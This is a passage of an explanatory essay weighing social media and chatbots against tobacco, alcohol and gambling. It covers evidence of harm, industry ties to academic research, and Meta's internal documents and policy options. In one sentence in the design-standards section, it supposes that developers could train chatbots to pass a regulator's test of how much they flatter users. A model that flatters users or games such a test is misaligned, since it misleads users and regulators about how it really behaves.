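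Haidt and Rausch therefore rely on experiments too. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) pools 32 trials with 5,544 participants, and Haidt and Rausch report that cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The participants were students or other adults, aged 23 on average. They knew they had cut down and may have expected to feel better. But such trials can also miss harm. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that depression which builds up over years may not lift in a few weeks, and they compare someone who quits while everyone else stays to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

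Official bodies have read this research very differently. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared reports by the Surgeon General, the American Psychological Association and the National Academies. The Surgeon General wanted to limit children's access further, while the National Academies cautioned against strict age limits. Together, the three bodies cited 617 academic papers, with an overlap of less than 1%. The committee that reported on smoking in 1964 did not face this kind of disagreement.

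Haidt and Rausch reply that nobody should wait for that kind of agreement. They ask whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents, and judge this by the standard of a civil trial, where the more probable side wins. If they are wrong, they argue, children merely wait until 16 for an account, but if they are right and nobody acts, millions of children suffer. This is a sensible standard for a product that children use, but the case against cigarettes met a much higher one. Their argument also understates the harm of a mistaken ban. In a Pew Research Center survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said that social media made them feel more accepted or better supported in tough times.

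The evidence on chatbots is even more limited. The trials of chatbot companionship described earlier lasted three or four weeks, too short to detect any harm that develops as slowly as lung cancer.

### What moderate users get

No amount of smoking is good for health overall. Smokers do get Parkinson's disease less often, but even one cigarette a day carries about half the extra heart risk of twenty. Light phone use doesn't show this pattern of harm. In 2017 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found that among 120,000 English 15-year-olds, those who used a smartphone for about two hours on a weekday had higher well-being than both heavy users and those who didn't use one. This is only a correlation, and teenagers without phones may differ in other ways. Still, ending smoking would improve almost every smoker's health, while ending social media would take something away from many people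 it doesn't harm.

Haidt and Rausch consider such benefits irrelevant to whether the product is safe, because teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. They are right about safety, but a lawmaker choosing between a ban and a time limit also has to know what each would take away from users, and regret is one guide to that. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 34% wished that Instagram had never been invented, compared with 47% for TikTok and 15% for YouTube. About 90% of smokers in the 2002 survey wished they had never started. The questions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a far larger share of social media users than of smokers are content with the product.

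A small harm to each user can add up. Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022), in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, accept that platforms do less damage to most users than cigarettes or opiates do, but note that platforms have far more users. They also compare platforms with the painkiller OxyContin, which helps a 70-year-old after an operation and ruins the life of someone addicted to it. In competition cases, courts usually treat higher output as a sign that consumers are better off. The three argue that if a company selling an addictive product points to rising output, it should also have to show that the extra use benefits people.

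Some of the worst harms on social media come from other users. In an internal survey that Arturo Béjar led at Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28% had seen bullying. Cigarettes don't expose smokers to abuse from other customers, so tobacco regulators never faced a similar problem. Reducing this harm takes moderation and limits on who can contact a child, and spending less time on the app helps only a little.

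Personalisation also makes the comparison harder. Two packs of the same brand are nearly identical, so doctors can learn about smokers in general by following a few thousand of them. If two girls spend the same hour on Instagram, one may see volleyball and the other extreme dieting. An average across the two describes neither girl, and only the company has a record of what each one saw. The product also changes constantly, so a trial of last year's feed or chatbot may be out of date by the time it is published.

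### Dependence and early use

Technology workers have compared their own products to drugs. In a message quoted in The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026), a Meta user-experience specialist allegedly told a colleague that "IG is a drug". This resembles the 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel called nicotine addictive, but a shocked remark in a chat is weaker evidence than a lawyer's considered statement about his company's business. There is better evidence about social media from the digital addiction experiment, in which researchers traced about a third of use to poor self-control.

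The two industries look more alike in how early they reach customers. In 2023 the Surgeon General reported that nearly 40% of American children aged 8 to 12 used social media, although most platforms set a minimum age of 13. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Outlines Economics of Addiction Business Model* (2026) describes an unsealed Instagram strategy of using teenagers to bring in their parents, siblings and grandparents. The group campaigns against Meta, whose executives deny that they make money from teenagers. Even if the group's account is right, the plan differs from R.J. Reynolds's interest in young "replacement smokers", because teenagers were meant to recruit relatives as well as become long-term customers.

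### Who controls the research?

Tobacco and technology companies are most alike in how they have treated research on their own products. Bak-Coleman, the philosopher of science O'Connor and their colleagues describe how a company can bias a field of research without faking anything, by keeping unwelcome studies private, publishing welcome ones and funding academics whose interests already suit it. Cigarette companies drew attention to other causes of lung cancer by promoting genuine research on asbestos, and Coca-Cola did the same with obesity by paying for research on exercise. The researchers think technology companies did something similar when they supported studies of why users share false news rather than how feeds spread it.

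They also object to how Meta's researchers judged whether results were due to chance. A study of Facebook's benefits for well-being accepted results that would appear up to one time in ten if there were no effect. The 2020 election experiments, which looked for harm, used a stricter test that allowed for the number of outcomes being checked. Researchers found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, which would have passed the looser test, but they treated it as inconclusive. The stricter test is better, because checking twenty outcomes at the usual one-in-twenty threshold produces about one false alarm on average even when there are no effects. The objection is fair in that the company did not apply the stricter test to the study of benefits.

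Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to count the ties between academics and companies. They took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for all 1,210 authors. They counted an author as having a tie if that person had worked for, received money from or written a paper with employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years for which the journal requires disclosure.

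- 49% of the articles had at least one author with a tie, but only 20% revealed one anywhere. Nearly a third therefore had ties that readers could not see.
- Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.
- About a third of the academic editors had ties, and the journals disclosed none of them.
- Adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the researchers conclude that about 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere between writing and publication.

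Ties were concentrated among prominent people. Only 21% of authors had any, but nearly everyone with six or more articles in these journals did.

These counts don't measure how much the ties matter. Under this definition, an author who has written one paper with a Microsoft employee has a tie when she later studies Facebook. The researchers did not test whether authors with ties reach friendlier conclusions. Ties were unusually common in work on sharing misinformation and unusually rare in work on how platforms operate. In mental health research, the subject of most of the lawsuits, they were about as common as in the field as a whole.

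Hidden industry ties also occur outside technology and tobacco. Mesa, in *Most Medical Papers Didn’t Disclose Industry Payments*, reports an analysis of clinical trials published in two leading medical journals in 2017, in which 81% of authors had failed to disclose industry payments. This is despite the claim by Isabelle Freiling, quoted in the University of Utah's *The elephant in the room for science communication*, that scientists would never accept such conflicts of interest in drug research. Critics of technology have interests too. According to Scientific American's *Does Psychology Have a Conflict-of-Interest Problem?*, Jean Twenge has declared income from consultancies and speakers' bureaus that she called unrelated to her research, while her website says her talks are about her findings.

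### What the court documents add

Documents made public in October 2026 are more damaging to Meta than any count, because they record what its staff wanted. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) reproduces the Guardian's account of minutes from March 2023. Staff discussed a "whisper strategy" for turning other academics against Haidt, and one entry reads "how do we get the academic community to disavow Haidt". The Guardian could not tell whether Meta acted on these ideas.

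According to passages listed in O'Connor (2026), *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, Meta's lawyers were stopping its researchers from studying young people's mental health. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that asked only about positive outcomes. Staff hoped to work with the National Academies on its review of social media and "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If that failed, they planned to work with another group and keep evaluations of product features out of the study.

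Meta now cites the National Academies' report to parents, pointing out on its website that the report has a whole chapter on the benefits of social media for teenagers. Nothing in O'Connor's list shows that the company got the influence it wanted, or that committee members knew of the plan. But Meta's involvement gives readers reason to ask who chose the questions.

Meta also buried one of its own findings. In a 2020 experiment with the research firm Nielsen, called Project Mercury, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to Haidt and Rausch, Meta then called off further work, and one employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (The National, 2025) reports that, according to Meta's spokesman,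 the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. As in the other trials, participants knew they had quit, but Meta should have published the result with a caution about this instead of hiding it.

Meta's hidden findings, however, were much less alarming than those of the cigarette companies. Academics working with Meta later published the same kind of result from a six-week experiment before the 2020 election, and the improvement was small. The academics leading that project took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner, whom they had invited to observe, praised the research in *Science* in 2023 but called it "independence by permission", because Meta decided what data existed and whether outsiders could study it. Outsiders often cannot check research on a platform without such permission. *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in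 Computational Social Science* reports that they could now repeat only 26% of the studies of technology platforms in three leading journals.

O'Connor writes that academics with industry funding or partners have asked her group to tone down its work. They object that technology does not harm people the way tobacco does, and that their friends at Meta are good researchers. Both points may be true, but they don't answer her argument, because a company can select honest researchers whose questions suit its interests.

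Critics of Haidt who took no money have a better complaint, which is that Meta's plan against him makes their honest doubts harder to hear. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, says that Meta does not fund her research and never approached her about what she says in public. According to Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, one Meta executive apparently hoped the statistician Andrew Gelman would write a "take-down piece", but Gelman says the company never contacted him about Haidt. Heer adds that Haidt's evidence may be weak even though Meta may have plotted against him. This differs from the tobacco case because cigarette companies spread doubt about a correct finding, while Haidt's is still unsettled.

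### Which tobacco measures could work?

Disclosure of internal research carries over best from tobacco, since the problem is nearly the same. The 1998 settlement made cigarette companies publish their documents, but only after decades of harm. A duty to publish would also give lawyers another reason to block studies, as Meta's lawyers already did. To work, the duty would have to require companies to run certain studies, as drug makers must run trials, and to let outsiders check the data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request access to platforms' internal data under European law.

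Design standards suit technology better than they suited tobacco. Most of the harm from a cigarette comes from burning it, while a company can remove autoplay and still have a product people want. But the safer design has to be the default. According to MLex (2026), lawyers for the states showed jurors an internal Meta document in August 2026 that called the company's reliance on opt-in safety tools "ineffective".

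A standard also needs a test of whether users end up better off. Regulators could measure how readily chatbots flatter people by giving every model the same prompts, but developers could then train a model to pass, much as cigarette makers designed light cigarettes to do well in smoking-machine tests. Meta's Project Daisy, an experiment in hiding like counts, was meant to relieve teenagers' anxiety, but internal documents suggest that Meta also wanted to improve its reputation, according to the Shorenstein Center.

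Age limits require an easy way to check age. A shop assistant can glance at a customer, but a website has to ask everyone for evidence, including adults. Age limits also depend on most children complying. Some young people would welcome such a limit. In a British survey cited by Haidt and Rausch, 55% of people aged 16 to 24 said life would be better if under-16s were banned from social media, and 22% said it would be worse. The anthropologist Mizuko Ito objects that the emphasis on bans has held back improvements to privacy and controls that would help people of all ages.

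General warnings about a feed have to be vague, because no statement as firm as "smoking causes lung cancer" is true for every user. Platforms could instead give each user a personal warning, such as how many nights last week she scrolled after midnight. Tailored messages influenced older smokers in North Carolina. But a reminder may help little if people already know they use their phones too much, as most participants in the digital addiction experiment did.

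The tax is the hardest tobacco policy to transfer because the apps are free. Maryland has taxed advertising revenue since 2022, but such a tax doesn't change what users pay, and it gives the company little reason to shorten visits while an extra hour costs it almost nothing. A charge on time would work in theory if it matched the $1.09 an hour at which the digital addiction researchers valued temptation. Under that charge, someone who used the apps for 105 minutes a day would pay about $700 a year for time she would have chosen anyway, and a person with good self-control would pay as well.

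### Are gambling and alcohol better precedents?

Gambling resembles social media more closely than smoking does in one respect, because it can become an addiction without a drug. Most people who gamble do it occasionally and come to little harm, but a small minority can supply much of the revenue, so revenue can be a bad measure of how many customers are satisfied. In 2020 a House of Lords committee reported that British gambling companies made 60% of their profits from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers, under 1% of adults, supplied about 40% of spending on gaming machines.

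Alcohol sales have a similar pattern. Aveek Bhattacharya, Colin Angus and colleagues estimated in 2018 that people drinking above the official guideline, about a quarter of the population, provided 68% of alcohol revenue in England. The 4% who drank at harmful levels provided 23%. In the United States, Philip Cook calculated that the heaviest-drinking tenth of adults average 74 drinks a week and consume more than half of all alcohol. He had nearly doubled what people reported drinking so that the total matched sales, which may exaggerate the heaviest drinkers' consumption.

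Social media use is probably less concentrated among heavy users, because nobody can scroll for more than 24 hours a day, while a gambler can lose a house in an evening. Haidt and Rausch report that American teenagers average nearly five hours a day on social media, and that a quarter of those aged 13 and 14 spend seven hours or more. If both figures held for the same group, the heaviest quarter would account for at least 35% of the time. That minimum is well below the 68% for English drinkers. Meta earns more when people scroll more, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), so heavy users matter to its profits, though probably less than problem gamblers matter to a casino's.

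Alcohol is a better guide than tobacco to who gains and who loses. Many people enjoy it with friends and come to little harm, a minority become dependent, and some of the harm falls on others. Governments therefore regulate it without trying to end its use. Since 2018 Scotland has set a minimum price per unit of alcohol, which mainly affects heavy drinkers because it raises the price of the cheap, strong drink they buy. Researchers estimated in 2023 that it had cut deaths caused wholly by alcohol by 13%. A limit that begins after two hours on an app works similarly, because it doesn't affect light users.

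Gambling is a better guide than tobacco to what regulators can do about a product's design. In 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines from £100 to £2, and in 2025 it capped stakes on online slot games at £5, or £2 for people under 25. Online gambling companies record every customer's bets, so regulators can require them to step in when a customer's losses grow. Platforms such as TikTok have equally detailed records of use, but harm to their users is harder to recognise than lost money.

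Neither precedent fits chatbots well yet. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue however much she uses the chatbot, but heavy use costs the company more in computing, so the company would prefer that she get her answer and stop there. That will change if chatbots come to depend on advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026.
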